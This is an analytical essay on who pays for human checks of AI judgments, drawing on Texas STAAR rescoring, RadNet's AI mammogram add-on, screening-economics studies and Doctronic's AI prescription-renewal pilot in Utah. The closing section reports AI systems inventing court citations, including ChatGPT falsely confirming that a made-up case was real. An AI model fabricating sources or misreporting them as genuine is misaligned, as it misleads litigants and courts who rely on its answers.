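The vast majority of students at Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas come from low-income families. Its principal, Ben Jones, thought parents were unlikely to risk $50 on a rescore and was glad the district took the risk for them, the Longview News-Journal reports. The district sent in 59 of the school's tests, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing it, which let one stay in a basketball class and gave another room in her schedule for an extra advanced course. At $50 for each of the 37 unchanged scores, the district would have owed $1,850, or about $264 for each new pass.

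A family with one test and a 28% chance of success will most likely pay $50 and get nothing. A district that sends 1,000 such tests can expect to pay $36,000 and see about 280 scores rise. If the results are independent, there is a 95% chance that its bill will fall between roughly $34,600 and $37,400. The average cost per test is the same for both, but the district can budget for it. The district's bill would be less predictable if the engine had mis-scored one question in the same way for a whole grade, because those scores would then all rise or all stay the same.

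Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because losing $50 wouldn't ruin most families. A district has other advantages that probably matter more. Its staff can read the essays against the scoring guide and pick out those that look too low. They learn the procedure once and then use it thousands of times. A district can also estimate p by sending a small batch first. Alpine's 79 tests would have cost it about $2,500, and it learned from them that more than a third of such requests succeed. A parent who loses $50 on a single essay learns almost nothing about whether another request would succeed.

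Districts also have more to gain. The state uses STAAR results to grade every school and district from A to F. According to the Texas Tribune's 2024 report, if a school fails five years in a row, the state education commissioner must either close it or replace the district's elected board with appointed managers. For students in grades 3 to 8, a low score doesn't affect grades or progress, though it can mean extra remedial lessons.

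These stakes affect which essays a district sends. One essay might have a 50% chance of a higher score, but the student would stay in the same performance band, so the district values the change at only $20. Sending it has an expected gain of $10 and an expected cost of $25. Another essay might have only a 20% chance of a higher score, but the student is just below the pass mark and the district values a pass at $1,000. Sending that essay has an expected gain of $200 and an expected cost of $40. The district should send only the second essay, even though the first is more likely to have the wrong score.

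Arlington, a large district near Dallas, did roughly this in 2025. Superintendent Matt Smith said in CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* that the district had looked for students "in a marginal range". The Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025) reported that the district sent in 4,370 tests and that about a quarter of those from grades 3 to 8 went up. CBS News put the cost to the district at more than $170,000. A problem at the agency kept the new scores out of the first published ratings, and the district appealed. Six schools then rose by a letter grade, one of them from F to D, and 38 others gained points within their grade. The district's overall rating rose from 76 to 77.

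It is unknown whether richer districts request rescoring more often. The figures the agency has given to the press do not break requests down by district wealth, or separate those that began with a parent from those that a district made on its own. More than 250 districts and charter school networks sent requests in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Menchaca's reporting. Texas has about 1,200, so most sent none. One of these, North East in San Antonio, reviewed its scores and decided that rescoring would not help its students or its ratings. Others may never have considered it. For a low-income student, having a district willing to risk the fee may matter more than the fee's size.

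### Whether a higher score means the first one was wrong

Elizalde said that the Dallas results had damaged trust in the system. When Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, wrote to the agency with similar concerns, an official replied that districts usually send only tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of going up, so their success rate is weak evidence about the tests they did not send. The official added that scores given by people also go up on rescoring, because any two readers will sometimes disagree about a piece of writing.

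The 2026 figures support the second reply. Menchaca reports that the engine had given 58% of the scores that rose and people had given 42%, so the number of raised scores overstates the engine's mistakes. If people score about a quarter of all answers, an answer scored by a person was about twice as likely to have its score raised as one scored by the engine. This does not prove that human scorers are worse than the engine, since they get the borderline answers and the agency has not said how many requests concerned each kind of scorer.

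The agency also points out that rescoring changed less than 0.5% of all written answers on the 2026 reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). That figure is not an error rate either, because it counts answers that nobody rechecked as if they had been scored correctly.

Five school districts, later joined by 28 more, sued to stop Texas from publishing its 2024 school ratings, arguing among other things that computer scoring was unreliable. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them on July 3, 2025. Members of the state's technical advisory committee had testified in detail that the scoring was valid, while the districts had offered only school administrators' doubts and no expert evidence. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, "but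 not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

The court was correct about this, and the way the state builds the engine makes the problem worse. The agency trains the engine to predict human scores and judges it by how often it matches them, so there is no separate standard for a correct score. Two equally good readers will sometimes give the same essay different scores by chance. Texas keeps the second score only when it is higher, so some scores would rise on rescoring even if nobody had made a mistake.

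Ordinary disagreement between readers seems a less likely explanation for the third-grade essays in Dallas that rose by four points or more out of ten, because readers who often differed that much would not be much use as scorers. But the district chose those essays. Determining whether the engine failed on a question or the district found the few bad scores would require independent rereadings of a random sample.

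### Rescoring without a request

In September 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 8, which requires the state to rescore certain essays by hand, without a request, from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency started early, with the December 2025 tests, as its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced. ECR, or extended constructed response, is the agency's term for an essay. If one more point would lift a student to the next performance level, a person now rescores the essay at no charge to the district.

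This is a simple form of triage. Students just below the pass mark, for whom a single point matters most, get a human check without anyone having to risk the fee, even if their family has never heard of rescoring and the district would not have paid for it. Bot Mutiny mentions one district that reacted by using its own requests for students two points short.

The rule selects essays for a second reading when one more point would change the student's result, regardless of how likely the score is to be wrong. If the engine marks an essay four points too low and leaves the student three points short, the essay is reread only if someone requests it. Students just above a threshold get no second reading, so the rule can find students who should have passed but can't find those who passed by mistake.

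The state does not appear to have published overall results, though the data exist. The Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* explains that each district receives a report with the original and new score of every essay the agency rescored automatically. Dallas officials estimated that automatic and requested rescores together improved the ratings of five schools in 2026, one from D to C and four from C to B, but they did not give separate estimates for the two kinds of rescore.

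The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that districts will still be able to request a rescore under the new tests that replace STAAR in 2027–28, and that the state will still cover the cost if the score improves. Students will write their essays in April, a month before the rest of the reading test, to leave time for scoring. In 2025, some students waited weeks after the school year ended to learn that they had passed.

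A larger correction in September 2026 involved questions that students answer by typing a number, a word or a short phrase, which the essay engine does not score. Agency experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, or 1.7%, The Texas Tribune reported. That is about twice as many as gained from all the paid requests that spring. The original scoring rules had been too strict for some answers, and an agency spokesperson gave the example of a student who types "ferst" for "first". Five districts and nine schools got a better rating as a result. Families and districts could not have obtained this correction through the $50 rescore, which covers only short written answers and essays.

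## Who buys the extra check

A Texas school district can read a student's essay before risking $50 on a second score, but a woman whose clinic offers an extra check on her mammogram can't read the image. She has to decide from what she knows about her own risk, what she can afford and how worried she is. RadNet, an American company with more than 400 imaging centres, has sold such a check since 2023. Its figures are among the few that link buying an extra check to what the check found.

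### RadNet's $40 add-on

In the US, usually only one radiologist reads a screening mammogram, and insurance normally pays for it. For an extra $40, RadNet also runs AI software on the images, and an expert breast radiologist reviews the case if the AI and the first radiologist disagree. If they agree, the $40 covers only the AI reading. This reverses the order of an essay rescore, because the AI checks a person's judgment first.

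DeepHealth, RadNet's AI subsidiary, published early results in *Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography*. Ten practices offered the program to 747,604 women over 12 months. Overall, 23% enrolled, rising to 33% in the final month. The share had reached 36% by December 2024, according to *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

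| | Enrolled | Not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.95 | 4.15 |
| Women called back for more images | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Call-backs that led to a cancer diagnosis | 5.4% | 4.6% |

Practices found 43% more cancers per 1,000 women among those who paid for the service than among those who did not. The researchers attributed 21 percentage points of this to the service and the other 22 to higher-risk women enrolling more often. By that estimate, each accounts for roughly 0.9 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

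The release does not explain how they made this division, and readers can't work it out from the figures in the table. That would require knowing how many cancers radiologists would have found in the same women without the service. Researchers can adjust for whatever the records contain, such as age or breast density. But a woman may have paid because she had felt a lump, or because her sister had just been diagnosed with cancer. If the records miss reasons like these, the estimate will attribute to the service cancers that an ordinary reading would have found anyway. The DeepHealth abstract acknowledges that the gap reflects both the programme's effect and self-selection.

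RadNet later studied the service when it carried no extra charge, so willingness to pay could not affect who received it. Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening* reports that the study, ASSURE, compared nearly 209,000 women who had the service with nearly 371,000 who had ordinary screening. The service found 21.6% more cancers, close to the 21% in the earlier estimate.

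If the service works equally well for women who pay, screening without it would have found about 4.9 cancers per 1,000 among them, instead of 5.95. That is still 18% more than among the women who declined. The two approaches therefore suggest that buyers had roughly 18% to 22% more cancer for a radiologist to find. But ASSURE was not a randomised trial, so its two groups may have differed in other ways.

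RadNet also has a commercial interest in the results. DeepHealth employees led both studies, and Gregory Sorensen, a co-author of both, is RadNet's chief science officer. Radiology Business' *Radiology practice SimonMed Imaging launches breast AI program charging $40 a pop* reports that RadNet's leaders expected its AI business to bring in more than $18 million, much of it from this add-on, which originally cost $60. Good results could also persuade insurers to pay for the service, and Sorensen told Medical Xpress (2024) that RadNet's goal was to stop charging patients once health plans did so. This interest is a reason to want an independent estimate of how much the service contributes, though it doesn't mean the figures are wrong.

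If the company's estimate is right, the service finds an extra 0.87 cancers per 1,000 women, so p × d is 0.00087 in the formula for when a check is worth buying. About 1,150 women must buy the service to find one extra cancer, and together they pay about $46,000. Ignoring hassle, the service is worth buying for a woman of average means if finding a cancer that the first reading missed is worth more than $46,000 to her. For a woman to whom money matters three times as much, it has to be worth more than $138,000.

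### Risk, income and worry

Selection on risk means the people who buy a check are more likely than others to have something for it to find. Selection on income means they have more money, and selection on worry means they are more anxious than others with the same risk. These often overlap. A woman whose mother had breast cancer may be both more worried and at higher risk, and whether she buys a check may still depend on whether she can afford it.

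In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 judgments, 50 of them wrong, and people buy 200 checks. Each check finds the error if there is one.

| Who buys the 200 checks | Error rate among buyers | Errors found | Checks per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 200 people | 5% | 10 | 20 |
| The 200 people at highest risk | 13% | 26 | 8 |
| Better-off people, with average risk | 5% | 10 | 20 |
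| Better-off people, with lower risk | 3% | 6 | 33 |
| Worried people, with average risk | 5% | 10 | 20 |
| Worried people, with lower risk | 4% | 8 | 25 |

Each check catches more errors on average when the people buying checks have a higher risk of error. Their income and worry affect that average only if they are correlated with risk. Worried people might have lower risk, for example, if they already take more precautions.

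As in the earlier example of 10,000 judgments, the yield can be normal even when access is very unequal. RadNet's higher detection rate is evidence that its buyers were at higher risk, but it is not evidence about their incomes.

### Who responds to advice

*Screening and Selection* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when medical advice, not price, changes who gets checked. American medical organisations had long recommended regular mammograms from age 40. A woman's risk of breast cancer rises only gradually around that age, so any abrupt change in mammogram results at 40 must come mainly from a change in who gets screened.

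Einav and colleagues used insurance claims covering 3.7 million women aged 35 to 50. The share having a mammogram rose from 8.9% at age 39 to 35.2% at 41, while the share of mammograms that found cancer fell from 0.84% to 0.56%. If the original 8.9% would have come anyway and their mammograms still found cancer at the old rate, a rough calculation suggests that about 0.47% of the additional women's mammograms found cancer, a little over half the rate among women who came without the advice.

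The newcomers' cancers also tended to be less advanced. In cancer registry data, the average tumour found at 41 was smaller than at 39, and a larger share of tumours had not yet spread into nearby tissue. The number of women with a false positive rose from about 10 to 40 per 1,000, mostly because many more women had a mammogram.

These women are harder to compare with those who stayed away, because nobody knows how many of that second group had cancer. Einav and colleagues estimated this with a clinical model of how breast tumours appear and grow. By their estimate, women who came because of the advice were much less likely to have invasive cancer than women who ignored it. The women who came were also more likely to have had flu shots and cervical screening. The two groups had broadly similar incomes and education, so the advice seems to have attracted health-conscious women more than rich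 ones.

These differences affect how much good the advice does. In the researchers' model, raising the recommended age from 40 to 45 would cause more than three times as many deaths if a random sample of women followed the advice as it does with the low-risk women who actually follow it. The benefit of offering a check therefore depends on who takes it, as well as on how well it works for an average person.

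In these data, people who seek a check unprompted seem to be at higher risk. This gives some support to letting people choose for themselves, but it doesn't show that charging a fee would select the right people. Testing that requires comparing the people who seek a check when it is free with those who seek one when they have to pay.

### Who responds to price

In 2002 and 2003, South Korea's national programme offered stomach and breast cancer screening to people aged 40 and over. Screening was free for people whose health insurance contributions were below a cutoff, and others paid half the price, at most $19 for men and $29 for women. *Three Essays on Health Economics* (Kim, 2013) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The employees in the study contributed a fixed share of their basic pay, so the two groups had almost the same income but faced different prices.

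Making cancer screening free more than doubled uptake. Uptake of breast screening, for example, rose by 10.7 percentage points. Kim found that screening detected no more cancers per person screened among those who paid than among those screened for free, which suggests that the fee had not mainly kept away people without cancer.

People who would pay the fee were more likely to have conditions other than cancer, such as gastritis or an ulcer, while those who came only when screening was free more often had normal results. Perhaps people could tell that something was wrong with their stomach, but not whether it was cancer.

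More than 80% of people did not take the public screening even when it was free. Of the men in this group, 0.54% died with stomach cancer within six years, compared with 0.34% of men who came only if screening was free and 0.24% of men who would pay. Kim had excluded people who already had stomach cancer, but the death rates still don't measure risk alone, because frail people may skip screening and people who skip it may be diagnosed later. Even so, the rates suggest that the people with most to gain stayed away whether or not there was a fee.

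In *When public health intervention is not successful*, a later version of this research, Kim and Lee (2017) give two reasons why the free screening programme failed to reduce cancer deaths. They conclude that people who came only because screening was free were much less likely to have cancer than people who never came, and that many of the cancers the programme found would soon have been found anyway through private screening or tests for symptoms.

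Comparing people with nearly equal incomes isolates the effect of price, but it can't show whether the fee deterred poor people more than rich ones. *Health Screening and Selection* (Park, 2025) provides evidence on this from a later period, using another feature of the Korean programme. The government pays 90% to 100% of the cost of several kinds of screening, but only in years when a person turns an even-numbered age. In a survey covering 2008 to 2018, the subsidy raised uptake of these screenings by 16 to 19 percentage points.

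People who came for screening only in subsidised years had 12% lower household income than those who came regardless of the subsidy, and were 40% less likely to have a college degree. They were also 68% more likely to learn from stomach screening that they had a stomach disease, anything from inflammation to cancer. So the full price appears to have deterred people who were poorer and, at least in this respect, sicker. Part of the health difference may come from timing, because people who skip a year have longer to develop a condition between tests. Park found no significant difference in diagnoses from breast, cervical or bowel screening.

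Park says Kim and Lee's findings agree with this, because the people who came only when screening was free had higher death rates than those who would pay. Kim puts more weight on the finding that the first group had no more cancer than the second. Both descriptions fit Kim's figures, and neither suggests that the people who would pay were those at greatest risk of cancer.

Park's results contrast with those of Einav and colleagues, who found that advice brought in women at lower risk than those already coming. Park suggests the kind of intervention may matter. A recommendation appeals to people who follow health advice, while a subsidy helps people whose main obstacle was money.

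### What women would pay for an AI reading

In a survey published in April 2026, Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues asked 2,534 women over 40 whether they would pay for an additional AI reading of a mammogram, as AuntMinnie's *Accuracy, ads influence women's willingness to pay for AI mammography* reports. They randomly varied the price and what they told the women about the AI.

| What varied | Version | Would pay |
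|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 | 24.4% |
| Price | $200 | 17.1% |
| Price | $500 | 13.4% |
| Information | Advertisement | 26.5% |
| Information | Good accuracy rates | 25.3% |
| Information | Good error rates | 14.2% |
| Information | Poor error rates | 7.0% |

Raising the price tenfold reduced willingness to pay by less than half. The information women saw had a larger effect. Those who saw an advertisement were almost four times as likely to say they would pay as those who saw poor error rates. Even good error rates were much less persuasive than good accuracy rates.

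Neither the price nor the information significantly changed how worried women were about breast cancer or how likely they thought they were to have it. The information probably changed women's view of d, the chance that the extra reading would help, but not of p. A clinic could therefore sell more checks by changing its leaflet, without attracting women who think they are at higher risk.

The survey respondents did not have to pay, but the share who said they would pay $50 (24.4%) is close to the share who enrolled in RadNet's programme in its first year of data (23%).

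In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a survey at a single medical centre, 52.0% of patients of high socioeconomic status and 28.1% of those of low socioeconomic status said they would pay extra for AI to look for diseases that a doctor might miss. The sample was small (around 220 people), and the question was about medical images in general. About 85% of respondents thought insurance should cover the service, so some patients who would not pay may want the check but object to the fee.

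### Who drops out when there is a fee

RadNet does not appear to have published enrolment figures by income or race. The closest comparison based on actual purchases is 3D mammography, a more detailed form of breast imaging. A university medical centre in California charged women $45 for it, refundable if their insurance later covered the scan, until it dropped the fee in January 2021. UCLA Health's *Removing out-of-pocket fee improves access to 3D mammography* describes a study of 13,284 women before and after the change, all of whom could choose between the 3D scan and an ordinary 2D one.

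The share choosing the 3D scan rose from 83.7% to 91.5%. The increase was 6.2 percentage points larger among Black and Hispanic patients than among white patients, and 5.0 points larger among Asian patients. Patients from poorer areas and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, also had larger increases than others. The $45 fee had evidently been a bigger obstacle for some groups than for others, but it was not the only one. Ridley's *Removing patient fees for DBT improves utilization, but inequity remains* reports that racial gaps persisted after the fee ended.

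Most women at the centre chose the 3D scan despite the fee, but most women offered RadNet's service declined it. Some who declined may have been short of money, while others may have doubted that the AI would help or seen no need for another reading. Without a breakdown of who declined and why, the California figures can suggest the direction of an income effect at RadNet but not its size.

Buyers may also end up paying more than the RadNet fee, because women who enrolled were more likely to be called back, and further images can bring another bill. In a survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Deductibles discourage patients from diagnostic breast imaging*, 18.2% of respondents said they would skip a mammogram if they had to pay a deductible for follow-up tests, as did 23.6% of women with household incomes below $35,000. The 2026 coverage rules should reduce this concern for most women with private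 insurance.

### Need or money

One argument for charging is that a price directs checks to the people who need them. RadNet's data can't confirm this, because they don't separate the effect of having to pay from the effect of having to choose. The women who paid had more cancer, which fits the argument, but higher-risk women may be more likely to want an extra reading whatever it costs. If RadNet offered it for free and let women choose, those who accepted might have just as high a risk as those who now pay.

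The Korean studies offer little support for the argument. In Kim's comparison, people who stayed away because of a fee had as much cancer as those who paid, and in Park's they had more stomach disease. The result was even worse in the American drug study discussed earlier, where the patients at highest risk cut back most.

The evidence is stronger for the opposing claim, that charging for checks directs them to people with money. Park found that people who came only with a subsidy were poorer, and ending the California fee made the most difference to disadvantaged patients. The survey of patients' preferences also supports this claim. The effect is not always large, though. Most women in California paid, or at least risked paying, a $45 charge, and some people who can easily afford a check will never want one.

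Both claims can also be true of the same service. RadNet's buyers may be richer than average and still have a higher risk of cancer. The fee would then exclude some poorer women at high risk, even though the average buyer had a good reason to pay. The company could test this by publishing enrolment and detection rates by income group.

Even if RadNet's own estimate is right, enrollment only weakly sorted women by cancer risk. If the 23% of women who enrolled had 22% more cancer than the rest, they would account for about 27% of the cancers, compared with 23% if the practices had picked the same number of women at random. Nearly three-quarters of the cancers would be among women who declined the service. The service found an extra 0.87 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 150 among the 172,000 who enrolled. If it worked as well for the other 576,000, it would have found about another 500, though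 some of these might never have caused harm.

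## Buying a check when the error is invisible

A woman considering RadNet's $40 reading may know of a lump or a family history that makes cancer more likely. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, or has it draft a court filing, often has no similar clue that the answer might be wrong. The answer reads smoothly whether or not it is right, and judging it requires the knowledge the person went to the AI for.

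### Services the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service like this a credence good, a term from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). The buyer can't judge its quality even after using it, whereas a shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying and the taste of tinned tuna after opening the tin. In the paper's example, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers in much the same way whether the organ was diseased or healthy, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

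A human check on an AI judgment can be a credence good in two ways. The subject can't tell beforehand whether the judgment needs checking. If the checker confirms it, the subject can't tell whether the checker examined the case or just accepted the AI's judgment.

Darby and Karni worried mostly about fraud. A mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair has a reason to report faults that don't exist. Paying someone else for the diagnosis removes that incentive but usually costs more, because a mechanic who has already opened the engine can repair it for less. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28% recommended treatment.

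With AI answers, the market can go wrong even if every seller is honest. In the formula for when a check is worth buying, p is the subject's own estimate of the chance of error. The subject buys a check if p × d × L exceeds the fee and hassle, but the check is worth q × d × L, where q is the real chance of error. A fee selects which answers get checked based on p, so it helps only to the extent that p tracks q.

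In an invented example, 1,000 people each get an AI answer, and 100 are wrong. Most of the wrong answers look as convincing as the right ones. A check fixes four errors in five, and each fix is worth $1,000.

| How the answer looks | Answers | Wrong | Real chance of error | Users' estimate | What users think a check is worth | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 80 | 20 | 25% | 30% | $240 | $200 |
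| Convincing | 920 | 80 | 8.7% | 2% | $16 | $70 |

If a check is free and the hassle of getting one amounts to $10, all 1,000 people get one, and checkers fix 80 of the 100 errors. If there is also a $39 fee, only the 80 people with odd-looking answers buy a check. Checkers then fix 16 errors and 84 remain, 80 of them in answers that looked fine. The other 920 checks would have cost $45,080 in fees and hassle, and would have fixed 64 more errors, a benefit worth $64,000.

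The result depends on users with convincing answers putting the chance of error at 2%. If they put it at 7%, they would value a check at $56 and buy it. So how well people sense that an AI answer might be wrong matters more here than the exact fee.

### A free answer and a $39 doctor

Doctronic's free chat and $39 video visit come close to this example. The company described the chat as private and anonymous by default, and said it had handled more than 14 million conversations, in its proposal to Utah, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Users decide whether to see a doctor afterwards, and they pay for the visit.

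The company earns money from the visit and none from the chat, so, like a mechanic who sells the repairs he recommends, it has a reason to suggest more visits than people need. If the chat fails to recommend a visit that a user needs, the company loses a sale, but the harm to the user may be much greater.

The proposal cites a study that bears on how often a visit would be worth $39. Doctronic's own scientists compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases.

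If only a different treatment plan counts as an error, q is at most 0.8%. A visit that fixes four out of five errors is then worth $39 only to someone who would lose about $6,100 or more from a mistake. If a different diagnosis counts, except where the experts preferred the AI, q could be as high as 12%, and the threshold drops to about $400. Even a user who had read the study would struggle to choose between those figures, and most users have only the chat to judge from.

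### What lay users notice

Experiments suggest that the chat is a poor guide. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and an AI the rest, and physicians had sorted the AI's answers by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the two sources apart. They trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate ones. In the terms used above, p hardly moved when q rose.

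In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) had people talk with AI models instead of reading a finished answer. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine. The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

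All three models date from 2024, and their successors have more medical knowledge. But even in 2024, gaps in medical knowledge were a smaller problem than users leaving out important symptoms and sometimes passing over a correct suggestion. A better model can generate better questions, but its advice still depends on what the user thinks to mention.

Neither experiment offered participants a paid human check, so neither directly shows who would buy one. But the results make it doubtful that people would spend $39 on the answers that need checking.

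### Checking every renewal in Utah

Utah has tried the other extreme, where a doctor checks every AI decision whether or not the patient sees a need for it. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions there under an agreement that suspends some of the state's rules on who may prescribe. The agreement covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle, and answer a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system also looks up their prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

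A mistaken renewal is hard for a patient to notice, because the pill is the same one they have been taking. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists information that a full medical record might contain and the pharmacy database might not: declining kidney function, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone on an antidepressant, or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The doctor who first prescribed the drug might catch the problem but gets no alert about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although the renewal does appear in the database.

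Doctronic's system refers a request to one of the company's doctors if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case looks too complex or suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review, and the agreement names no fee for it. A patient whose request the system does not clear can get a code for a free video visit, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). So Doctronic, not the patient, pays for the doctor when its system holds up a renewal.

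This reverses the incentive. Each extra referral now uses a doctor's time for no fee, so a company in that position would prefer its system to approve more. The agreement addresses this by having doctors review approvals as well, in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals that doctors review | Timing of the review |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
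| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | After it has gone |
| Three | 5–10% each month | After it has gone |

The state has since lengthened phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office's approval.

The Office published results from the first five months in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a recent lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*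 reports that 97% of the recommended renewals were found appropriate by at least one doctor.

Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 requests to make them easier to follow, and the actual counts were different.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agrees | 655 |
| – only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
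| – neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the request to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor finds the referral appropriate | 193 |
| – doctor finds it overly cautious | 87 |

The increase in the agreement rate from 91% to 97% is biased upward because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved. The extra review could raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some of them. The Texas rescoring rule has the same bias because it keeps a second score only when it is higher.

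The Office interprets the disagreements as ordinary differences between doctors. It reported in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. That is a reasonable standard for a routine task, and it resembles how Texas judges its essay engine. But agreement can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the doctors share. Some shared mistakes are likely because the reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the chatbot's questions didn't uncover it, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

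The terms of Doctronic's pilot set no minimum agreement rate for the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, which runs a similar pilot, to show more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would have met the first requirement. At the launch, the state's spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' more than 99% of the time. That number appears to come from the study of urgent-care visits, which did not test renewals.

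About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. The Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Many doctors still object to the pilot. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately. Board members complained that they had learned of the pilot only after the system was live, and argued that every refill needs a fresh assessment because patients can otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answer covers only phase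 one, but the board's argument is strongest for phase three, when most patients will get a renewal that no doctor has seen. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board with concerns in June.

The criticism has changed the pilot somewhat. The state removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In its May memo, the Office also proposed blood tests and regular doctor's visits for patients on certain blood thinners and on the diuretic chlorthalidone. This proposal seems inconsistent with the Office's assurance in the same memo that the list excludes drugs needing routine lab monitoring.

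The memo also criticized Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If courts had upheld those terms, a patient harmed by an undetected error would have borne nearly all of the loss. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

In July, executives expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. But the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The agreement's initial term ran to October 2026, and extending it requires a new decision by the Office.

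One of the memo's proposals would directly test this section's argument. On a patient's first or second visit to the site, Doctronic would recommend that they either share their medical record or have a free video visit with one of its doctors. It would record why people declined, with "absence of perceived clinical need" as one possible reason. If many patients gave that reason, and their records later showed problems that a doctor would have acted on, Utah would have measured the gap between p and q with the fee set at zero.

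### Invented citations in court

AI systems that draft legal documents sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. An invented case has a plausible name, a court, a date and often a quotation. It looks real to people without legal training, and such cases have fooled many lawyers too.

A made-up case citation is much easier to find than a bad prescription. Anyone who searches a legal database for the case will see that it is missing, usually within minutes and often for free. People skip the search because they see no need for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real and accepted its answer that it was. Checking whether a real decision supports the argument is harder, and a layperson may well need a lawyer to do it.

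Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It had passed 1,000 cases by the spring of 2026, when he was adding several a day. People without lawyers accounted for more than half.

The database counts only detected cases. Somebody has to look the citation up, a judge has to mention it in a decision, and the decision has to reach Charlotin. If the parties settle before a judge reads the filing, the error never appears. The share of people without lawyers is therefore their share of detected cases. They may use AI more, check it less, or face opponents whose lawyers look up every case.

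Judges sometimes rely, or nearly rely, on invented citations. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce-related order because the trial judge had relied on two cases that did not exist. The losing side discovered this only on appeal. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of an insurance dispute in California found a brief's authorities persuasive and looked them up to learn more. He discovered that some did not exist and wrote that he had nearly included them in an order.

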